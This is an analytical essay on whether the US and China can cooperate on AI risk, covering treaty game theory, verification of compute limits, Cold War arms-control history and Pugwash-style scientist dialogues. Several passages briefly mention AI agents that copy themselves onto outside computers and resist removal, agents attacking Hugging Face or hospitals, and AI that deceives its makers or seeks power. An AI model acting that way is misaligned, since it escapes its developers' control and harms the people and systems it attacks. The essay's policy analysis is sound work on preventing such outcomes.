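American and Chinese concerns about AI partly overlap. The Straits Times counts attacks on infrastructure, help with bioweapons and runaway agents among the shared concerns, but treats military use and mass surveillance as possible sources of conflict. China's rules for public AI services also forbid content that threatens the state's authority, which Washington is unlikely to want to help protect. American officials worry that China will overtake them, and any joint programme that relieved that fear would create the same fear in Beijing.

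Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic aim for the November talks was to compare how each country sees the risks. This comparison matters because differences in belief can determine what kind of agreement will work. Suppose that, in the earlier game of restraint, one government thinks racing alone would add 5 percentage points to the risk, and the other thinks it would add 15. The less worried government will race whatever the other does, so the more worried one will race too, even though it would have held back if the other had shared its fears.

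Both governments would still prefer mutual restraint to a race, but the more worried one cannot secure mutual restraint just by being trustworthy and needs an agreement with enforcement.

The more worried government could also offer to pay the other. Suppose a joint limit costs each government 8, and one expects it to prevent damage worth 15 while the other expects 5. The worried government expects to gain 7 and the other to lose 3, so any payment between 3 and 7, perhaps in the form of lower tariffs, would leave both better off by their own estimates. Richer members of the ozone treaty did something similar from 1990, when they began paying poorer members to give up CFCs. But a government that expects to be paid for its restraint has an incentive to hide its fears, and one that admits them may have to pay more. The less worried government may also suspect that its rival is exaggerating the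 danger to slow it down.

A conditional agreement would be less of a burden. The two governments could commit now to limits that take effect only after a specified event, such as an agent copying itself onto outside computers and staying there for a day despite its developer's attempts to remove it. Suppose the more worried government puts the chance of this within five years at 30 percent, and the other puts it at 10 percent. Limits with a burden of 8 would then have an expected burden of only 0.8 for the less worried government, and if the event happened, that government would probably have become more worried anyway. The Montreal Protocol worked partly like this. Its members had to review the science regularly, and in 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. For AI, however, each government would have to be able to detect the event in the other's country, which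 could be hard, since OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

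## Could each side check that the other was keeping an agreement?

An agreement that takes effect only after a dangerous event is worth little if one government can hide the event. Any agreement to show restraint has the same problem. The usual remedy is verification, the methods each side uses to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

The smallpox campaign needed some checking too. The WHO certified a country as free of the disease only after two years without a case, and international teams looked for patients whom local officials had missed. But no country wanted to keep the disease, so the teams mainly checked whether officials had searched hard enough. Governments could rarely hide cases for long. Iran concealed an outbreak that began in 1970, but the disease spread to neighbouring countries and reached Yugoslavia in 1972.

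Mutual restraint needs stricter checking because cheating can pay. In the first version of the restraint game, where the prize for racing alone was 10, a state got 3 by racing while its rival held back, −2 if both held back and −12 if both raced. Suppose the rival catches a cheat with probability q and then races too. The cheat can expect

3(1 − q) − 12q = 3 − 15q,

which is worse than −2 once q is more than one-third. Checks that caught two cheats in five would therefore be good enough. If the prize were 50, however, they would have to catch more than 82 percent. Governments that expect AI to decide who dominates the world need much better verification than governments that expect it to bring a modest lead.

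Each side also needs to catch cheating early. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to stop the other side from benefiting from it.

### Why inspectors may learn too little or too much

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to verify limits on it. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, whereas inspectors who examine its satellites may learn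 how its whole army navigates and communicates.

Agreements are hardest to reach when inspectors can't learn enough about a technology from a distance to check compliance, but would learn too many of the other side's secrets by examining it up close. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
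| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes, missiles and space rockets look different and use different sites | For a few tasks | SALT and later treaties |
| Nuclear technology | No, the same plants can make fuel and bomb material | For a few tasks | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with international inspections |
| Biological agents since 1953 | No, the same equipment grows microbes for vaccines and weapons | In few military units but many industries | A ban without inspections |
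| AI | Probably not, since the differences lie inside the software | Increasingly, in both armies and businesses | Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts at control to fail |

Agreements can become easier or harder to check as a technology changes. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. Over the next few years the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos and built larger rockets for space. American intelligence could then tell the two apart, and by the SALT talks of the 1970s the United States had stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to control over the same period, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed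 three times between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period. Of the five cases that fell into the dead zone, only biological weapons produced an agreement. This supports the theory reasonably well, though one of the five is motor vehicles, which hardly anyone has wanted to ban. Chemical weapons are also hard for the theory to explain. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same scores, yet put only biological technology in the dead zone. Chemical plants did end up with the detailed inspections that their owners helped to design.

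Quantity is a likely reason for the difference. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas, so inspectors can ignore a plant that handles very little. But microbes multiply, so a government can start a new stock from one vial.

AI resembles chemicals during training, which takes tens of thousands of chips for a frontier model, and microbes afterward, when anyone with the finished model can copy it in hours. A limit on training should therefore be much easier to verify than a limit on owning or using models. It could also apply to every large training run, military or civilian, so inspectors would not have to tell the two apart.

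### Measuring a rival's bomb

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither ratified the treaty for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion in the other's country. Moscow thought distant seismometers were good enough. Seismologists estimate an explosion's force, Y, in kilotons, from its magnitude, m, using a formula of the form

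m = a + b log₁₀Y,

where b is about 0.75 and a depends on the local rock. If a is wrong by 0.3, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like an illegal one of 377. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the limit, partly on the basis of such estimates. A private American group had put seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986, but the administration wanted to measure explosions from much closer.

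Its preferred method was CORRTEX, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* described in March 1988. Engineers lower an electrical cable into the hole that holds the bomb or one beside it. The explosion crushes the cable, and how fast it does so shows how powerful the explosion was.

The two governments decided to try out both methods. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported in December 1987 that their plan allowed each side to measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, for another on 14 September. Both teams measured the force of both explosions on site. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint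 Verification Experiment*, this was the first time scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting the Americans mattered more than the measurements.

The White House had a stake in the result, since it said on the day of the Nevada test that it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). After the second test, it declared the method effective and "nonintrusive" in another statement (Reagan Library). But the Soviet Union did accept the method. In 1990 the two governments agreed that each could use such measurements on any test the other expected to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty took effect that December.

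The experiment succeeded under very favourable conditions. The scientists had to measure one number, at a place and time the host had announced, and nobody could set off a 150-kiloton bomb in secret. A similar experiment for AI might let each government measure how much computation the other used in a declared training run. It could settle a dispute about measuring instruments, as the 1988 tests did, but it would not detect undeclared runs.

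### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted the ban even though it could not check whether others complied. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them.

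The Soviet Union then enlarged its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that officially made drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed about 30,000 people at its peak. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, including chambers for testing how germs spread in the air. Their hosts said it was all for defence or medicine, and the visitors, unlike the scientists in Nevada, had no single number they could measure to check that claim.

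Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. These are the two problems in Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Technology was only part of the reason for the failure. In 1972 the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory for nearly any purpose, and even imperfect inspections would have made it riskier to run a weapons programme of that size.

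### Counting the chips

An agreement on AI could require checks on who owns the chips, where the data centres are, what the chips are training, and whether a company ran the safety tests it declared. The first two are the easiest to check because chips and data centres are physical objects.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Illinois law begins to apply. An H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and about 4 × 10¹⁴ in a typical training run. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a cheat who wanted to finish in that time would need

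10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, training an equally capable model takes a third as many operations, and the cheating side needs only about 9,600 chips. The table shows what happens if methods keep improving at that rate. It uses the estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

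| Years from now | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29 MW | A building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1 | 9,600 | Just under 10 MW | Similar equipment, near the limit of reliable detection |
| 2 | 3,200 | 3 MW | Something easily mistaken for an ordinary commercial building |
| 4 | 360 | 0.4 MW | A few shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning |

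Larger sites can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A centre with 10,000 of these chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers normally found on much bigger buildings. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a supermarket or hotel. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is a single public study with very few small sites. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the test did not involve a government trying to hide its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a government might conceal 10,000 chips, or even 100,000.

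The limit on operations would also have to fall as methods improved, or companies could legally train increasingly dangerous models. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the same arithmetic, a cheat could exceed that limit in 100 days with about 290 chips.

Inspectors could also start from sales records. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has matched only 15 percent of them to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Those would be enough for more than 30 of the 29,000-chip runs at once, although they are presumably scattered among many owners.

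New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory. That may be technically possible, but China would have to let foreign inspectors into its own chip factories, which it is building so that it does not depend on suppliers Washington can influence.

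### What a visible data centre does not reveal

An inspector who finds a data centre can estimate roughly how many chips it could hold, but can't tell from that what they are doing. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Training has traditionally required more constant communication between chips, which shows up in network traffic and power use. But in some newer methods, the model spends most of its training time producing answers for the developer to score, which looks much more like serving customers. A company could also hide a banned training run on 29,000 chips inside a centre that uses 100,000 others legally.

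The inspector therefore needs evidence from inside. One proposal, which Yonadav Shavit developed in 2023, works like a tax audit:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the data and settings used between them.
2. The inspector picks some of these stretches at random.
3. Starting from the earlier copy, the inspector repeats the training and checks that it produces the later one.

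If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the stretches of a training run, checking 50 of them has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of catching at least one false stretch. In a run with 10,000 stretches, this would take 0.5 percent as much computation as the original training.

The audit still has two weaknesses. Repeating a training run does not give exactly the same result, so inspectors must accept small differences, which a skilled cheat might exploit. Inspectors also need the developer's model and data, which are its most valuable secrets, and a computer that both governments trust not to leak them or give false results.

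Safety tests raise similar difficulties. An inspector could repeat a declared test and record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters. Comparing this with the fingerprint of the released model would show whether the two were the same, but not whether the company had tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities during its own testing.

### What works and what exists only on paper

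Researchers can find large, unconcealed data centres and trace the owners of most chips. Engineers can also estimate where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A signal in an optical cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional location software for its customers. These methods don't show what a chip is computing.

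Proposals for checking this are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. These records would provide raw evidence for later checks, but the proposal does not cover chips that a government has not declared. Researchers have not yet shown that any of these methods works at a frontier data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

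If the checks prove inadequate, inspectors could make sure chips are switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this wherever its proposed international body could not rule out banned training. Switching off a data centre is simple to verify but expensive, because the owner also loses every legitimate use of it.

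Even perfect control of chips would not stop researchers from finding better training methods, which reduce the number of chips a cheat needs from 29,000 to 9,600. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore lists 28 possible ways for governments to verify limits on the research itself, including protection for whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready to use. A few people with an idea are much harder to find than a building full of chips. Whistleblowers might help, but the Soviet biological programme ran for more than 15 years before Pasechnik defected.

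*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* rates verification among the safer subjects for joint research, so the two governments could begin by testing verification methods on an old open-weight model.

### Which agreements can do without it?

David Sacks complains that the United States cannot verify what China does, and he is largely right about a limit on frontier training. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about monitoring known chips, but they do not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who is more hopeful. Baker thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, but only if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods before they need them. This is plausible while dangerous training takes tens of thousands of chips, but that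 may not be the case for long.

Much of what the two governments are discussing needs far less verification. If Beijing warns Washington that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking American hospitals, the hospitals can check their own computers. If Beijing stays silent, Washington is no worse off than it would be without a warning line, as long as it does not take silence as proof that nothing is wrong. A shared test method needs even less trust, because American engineers can run the test on their own models to see whether it is useful. They would need to verify Chinese results only if they planned to rely on them, for example by accepting a claim that an unreleased Chinese model was safe.

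Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with technologies like AI, because outsiders can see the effects of an action even when they cannot inspect the system behind it. For example, the two governments could agree not to let AI agents attack each other's power grids. Each would notice if its electricity failed, although it might not know whom to blame. But a government would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. It might accept that for a brief power cut, but not for an AI system that nobody can shut down.

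## What did scientists' networks such as Pugwash contribute during the Cold War?

Scientists sometimes worked out how to check an arms agreement before their governments did. In 1986, American scientists were running seismometers in Soviet Kazakhstan, two years before the superpowers officially measured each other's nuclear tests. They got there through personal contacts with Soviet scientists. Such contacts had begun in the 1950s, above all at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons in private. Pugwash is the standard example of a Track II dialogue: regular talks between experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but it is much harder to establish whether it changed what governments did.

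### How the conferences worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far larger than its designers expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone, and one of them died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars published a manifesto that asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger of such weapons. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had an estate.

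*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how this grew into an organization. A committee with American, British and Soviet members chose whom to invite, and the guests came as individuals. They talked privately for three to five days, after which the organizers published a statement of their conclusions. The London conference of 1962 drew 175 people. According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019), the American branch estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, but it usually had to manage on about half of that.

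Pugwash participants reached their governments through their jobs and friendships. Several of the Americans advised the White House or the Pentagon. The Soviet scientists belonged to the Academy of Sciences, whose leaders knew the men at the top of the Communist Party. By 1967 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash from London, was calling it a channel through which "ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially".

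### The test ban of 1963

The superpowers and Britain had been negotiating since 1958 to end all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main obstacle, because distant seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to reduce the number of inspectors needed. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of these stations and two or three inspections a year.

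The Americans wanted more inspections and never officially went below seven. Khrushchev complained that they had led him to expect two or three would be enough. One source of the misunderstanding was apparently a conversation between a Soviet scientist and Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, who had also attended Pugwash. Wiesner seems to have meant that a small offer would get the bargaining started, but the Soviets thought it would be enough for a deal. Unofficial channels always carry this risk, because the listener can't be sure whether he is hearing a government's position or one man's opinion.

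The treaty of August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The scientists' most specific proposal, the black boxes, was meant for monitoring underground tests. The governments dropped those tests from the ban, so the treaty did not need the boxes.

Some of the people who negotiated the test ban treaty directly credited Pugwash, according to the literature review that Karnofsky summarizes. Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* says more modestly that the meetings played "useful background roles". That seems about right. Pugwash gave scientists from both blocs an early chance to compare what they knew about fallout, and public fear of fallout pushed governments towards a ban. But the Cuban missile crisis also pushed them towards one, and nobody has shown that the treaty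 would have failed without the conferences.

### The missile defence treaty of 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each superpower's defences against incoming nuclear missiles to two sites, then to one from 1974. American scientists had to explain why two enemies should both want to do without such defences, because most people assume at first that a defence can't hurt anybody.

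Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of the victim's. The surviving 200 could still devastate the attacker, so neither side attacks. Now suppose one side builds a defence that can stop 300 warheads. The defence is little use against a surprise attack, because 700 of the enemy's 1,000 warheads would get through. But if its owner strikes first, it can stop all 200 surviving warheads. This makes a crisis more dangerous, because the owner has a reason to attack and the rival has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. The rival also has a reason to build more weapons, since it would need 2,500 warheads to have 500 left after an attack and get 200 of them past the defence.

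Jack Ruina, who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, recalls that American scientists proposed a treaty to limit missile defences that year. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January but more sympathetic later in the year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after these meetings thought the discussions had changed his mind. This is good evidence that the scientists persuaded at least one important colleague.

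It is much harder to show that he and his colleagues then persuaded the Soviet leaders. In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what looked like a new defensive missile through Moscow. In June 1967, three years after Udaipur, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the case against missile defence to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister and one of the men who would decide. Kosygin angrily rejected it. But the Soviet government later used the same argument in its negotiations with the Americans.

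The scientists had opportunities to make their case to leaders in the meantime, but very little direct evidence survives that they did. Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials, and they had other reasons to sign. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) lists several, including fear of America's technological lead, a wish to be recognized as an equal, and the hope of saving money.

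Rani thinks the scientists' influence depended on whether Soviet leaders still believed that missile defence could work. If the leaders had given up on it, they had little to lose by agreeing to limits, whatever the scientists told them. If they were still hopeful, they needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists' argument was probably crucial. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely, so the chance that the scientists were decisive is at most even, which is lower than Rani's description of the treaty as a "big win" for Track II diplomacy suggests. Even that chance would be a remarkable return on a budget of $50,000 a year. However, Rani deliberately chose a case that looked like a great success, so it doesn't tell us what to expect from an ordinary dialogue.

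### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1986 project grew out of a different argument about missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would try to build a shield against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* describes how the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov then set up a committee of scientists within the Academy, which also sought out American colleagues. Based on its studies, the committee advised the Soviet government not to copy Reagan's programme, because countermeasures could defeat such a shield far more cheaply.

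In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near the two countries' main test sites. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site.

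At first the team had no Soviet tests to record. It measured background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which affects how small an explosion a station can detect. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. That September the team set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes, about a thousandth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the stations recorded them.

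The evidence that scientists made a difference is strongest for this project. They proposed it, raised private money for it and carried it out while the American government was refusing to join the moratorium. It showed that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put instruments near one of its most secret sites, which many Americans had thought impossible. Its effect on policy was smaller. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union also held back, and supporters could cite the new stations. But the House gave way that October, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland, and both countries went on testing.

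### How did the ideas reach Moscow?

An epistemic community, as political scientists use the term, is a network of experts who advise governments on a problem, share methods and beliefs about it, agree on what counts as good evidence, and want broadly the same policy. Emanuel Adler argues that an American community of this kind invented nuclear arms control in the late 1950s. It included economists such as Thomas Schelling, who studied how enemies bargain, and physicists who had worked on weapons and come to doubt that any defence could protect cities. They disagreed about a good deal, but all believed that two enemies could make themselves safer by limiting certain weapons.

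In Adler's account, the American government first adopted these ideas as the basis for its negotiating position. They then spread to Moscow through official talks and meetings like Pugwash, and ended up in the 1972 treaty. The community he describes was national, so his theory doesn't require Soviet scientists to have belonged to it or to have been free to say what they thought.

The scientists also had to win the argument at home. McNamara disliked missile defence, but in September 1967 he announced that the United States would build a limited system. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured the system, estimated that about 90 percent of the scientists who spoke publicly in the debate that followed opposed it. In 1969 the system's successor survived in the Senate by a single vote.

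In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to study the Soviet side. He concludes that foreign scientists and activists sometimes had a crucial influence, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened Soviet moderates. He argues that this depended on access to the leader. Few people in the Soviet Union could get a new idea to the leader, but a leader who liked it could usually put it into practice. In the United States, far more people could get a hearing for their proposals, but there were also far more people who could block them.

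This fits the 1986 project well. Velikhov advised Gorbachev, and the seismologists were at work within weeks of signing their agreement, even though the Soviet military disliked having foreigners near the site. It is harder to choose between Adler and Evangelista on missile defence, since both scientists and officials brought the same argument to Moscow. The scientists brought it first, but the officials could offer something in return. The Soviet archives may never settle the question. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista says he found less in them than one might hope. Rani relies mainly on Evangelista's book, so the two are not independent sources.

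### Were the scientists being used?

The Soviet state decided which of its scientists could attend Pugwash, and in the early years it tried to dictate what they said there. One regular participant was a KGB agent. In 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted whether Pugwash was consistently non-governmental. Western governments suspected it was a propaganda exercise, and Eaton added to their suspicion because he was friendly with Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The organizers stopped taking his money, although they had trouble replacing it.

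The propaganda charge fits the early years better than the later ones. In 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation moved towards the American view of missile defence while his government was still showing off its own. At a conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, a disagreement that a propaganda campaign would be unlikely to allow. State control was also useful in one respect, because the Soviet government watched Pugwash closely and its leaders were therefore more likely to hear what the Americans said there.

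Some critics argue that leaders used the scientists to justify what they had already decided. This is partly true of all three cases. Khrushchev liked the black boxes because they might let him avoid inspections, which he had never wanted. Soviet negotiators may have adopted the American argument about missile defence only because their counterparts understood it. Gorbachev had stopped testing before the NRDC arrived, and the seismometers were good publicity for him. He later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons, but he may have overstated their influence out of courtesy.

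Still, a leader who wants an agreement needs to know what to propose and whether it can work. The scientists could supply that knowledge even if they changed nobody's basic aims. Evangelista argued against the common view that the activists had a negligible influence and that Reagan alone ended the Cold War. Reagan took office in 1981, so his presidency can't explain the treaties of 1963 and 1972.

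### When the networks mattered

All three cases are ones in which something happened, so they can't prove which conditions were necessary. They do have several in common.

The first is technical authority. Ruina had run the agency responsible for much of America's research on missile defence, so a Soviet physicist had more reason to listen to his doubts that it would work than to a campaigner's. Lev Artsimovich, a senior Soviet scientist whom von Hippel mentions in connection with the 1964 talks, led his country's research on nuclear fusion.

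The participants also had access to people with the power to act. Rani suspects that a dialogue has much less influence if its members lack such connections. But scientists can use these connections for any cause. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a vice-president of the same Academy, helped persuade Soviet leaders to use the new molecular biology for weapons. Pugwash had set up a study group on biological weapons in 1964 and often receives some credit for the 1972 convention that banned them, but the Soviet Union secretly violated that convention.

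Scientific exchanges were easier because both sides knew roughly what was secret. Scientists with security clearances could go to prison for describing a warhead, but they could openly discuss how missile defence affects an arms race or how seismic waves travel through rock. The American briefings on nuclear locks in 1963 also left out secret information. In Kazakhstan, the Soviets protected secrets by having the seismometers switched off during tests. The Americans lost some useful data as a result, but without this restriction the Soviet military would probably have stopped the project.

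Finally, the scientists kept meeting. When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy together, and few knew each other. By 1964 they knew each other well enough to meet outside the conferences, and a smaller Soviet–American group met for a decade from 1965. In Udaipur, the Americans failed to convince the head of the Soviet delegation, but they saw him again within months and could answer his objections.

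## Do ties between US and Chinese AI researchers work the same way?

American and Chinese AI researchers have far more contact than American and Soviet scientists had in the 1950s. They can read each other's papers the day they appear, and many of them studied or worked together. They also meet in private dialogues much like the Pugwash conferences. But most of the people at these meetings are academics and former officials, while companies build the most capable models and treat their methods as trade secrets.

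### Papers and careers

American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete figures. However, a large majority of American papers on AI safety have no foreign author.

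Other counts suggest that joint work has levelled off. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of joint American–Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. At NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, Wired magazine found that researchers at American and Chinese institutions had written 134 of 4,497 papers together in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, but Wired used an AI program to sort the papers, and errors in sorting could account for a difference that small.

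AI researchers in the United States and China have shared training that nuclear weapons scientists in the two Cold War blocs lacked. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. The idea made it practical to train much deeper networks, and American companies still use it in their models.

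### What the scientists' meetings agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest counterpart to Pugwash. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who joined later, have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meetings to Pugwash. The participants cited Cold War scientific cooperation in their Beijing statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

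| Meeting | Main proposals | Prominent participants | Closest later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | No leading developer has promised a third |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should build AI that copies or improves itself on its own, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Bengio, Hinton, Yao | In May 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own danger limits |
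| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, independent research on verification | Bengio, Hinton, Yao | The planned incident channel would cover a small part of this |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safeguards against AI that deceives its makers; red lines that others can check | Hinton, Yao | Governments have not agreed on red lines |
| London, April 2026 | Tests before release, delays where needed, shared warnings about cyberattacks | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | In June 2026 Washington began a voluntary scheme for testing models before release |

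The proposals have become more practical. The Beijing group drew its red lines without settling how anyone would enforce them, and *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the Venice meeting as an attempt to work that out. The scientists there wanted developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the lines. According to Noema, they also suggested that countries could admit only compliant products to their markets, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found the group's proposals unusually suitable for rivals, because they were unlikely to strengthen China's military or reveal Western secrets. But the proposals would require both governments to regulate their own developers more strictly, which has been the harder thing to get from Washington.

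The London signatories focused on third parties. They expected people with very few resources to gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. But the English and Chinese versions of their text differ on a central point. The English version, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), recommends that states "commit to prevention efforts", which a government could do without speaking to its rival. The official Chinese translation recommends that they commit to making those efforts together.

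There is little evidence that anyone acted because of these statements. The day after the Beijing group agreed on its red lines, it presented them to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but this is the organizers' own account, and officials can be enthusiastic at a meeting without committing to act.

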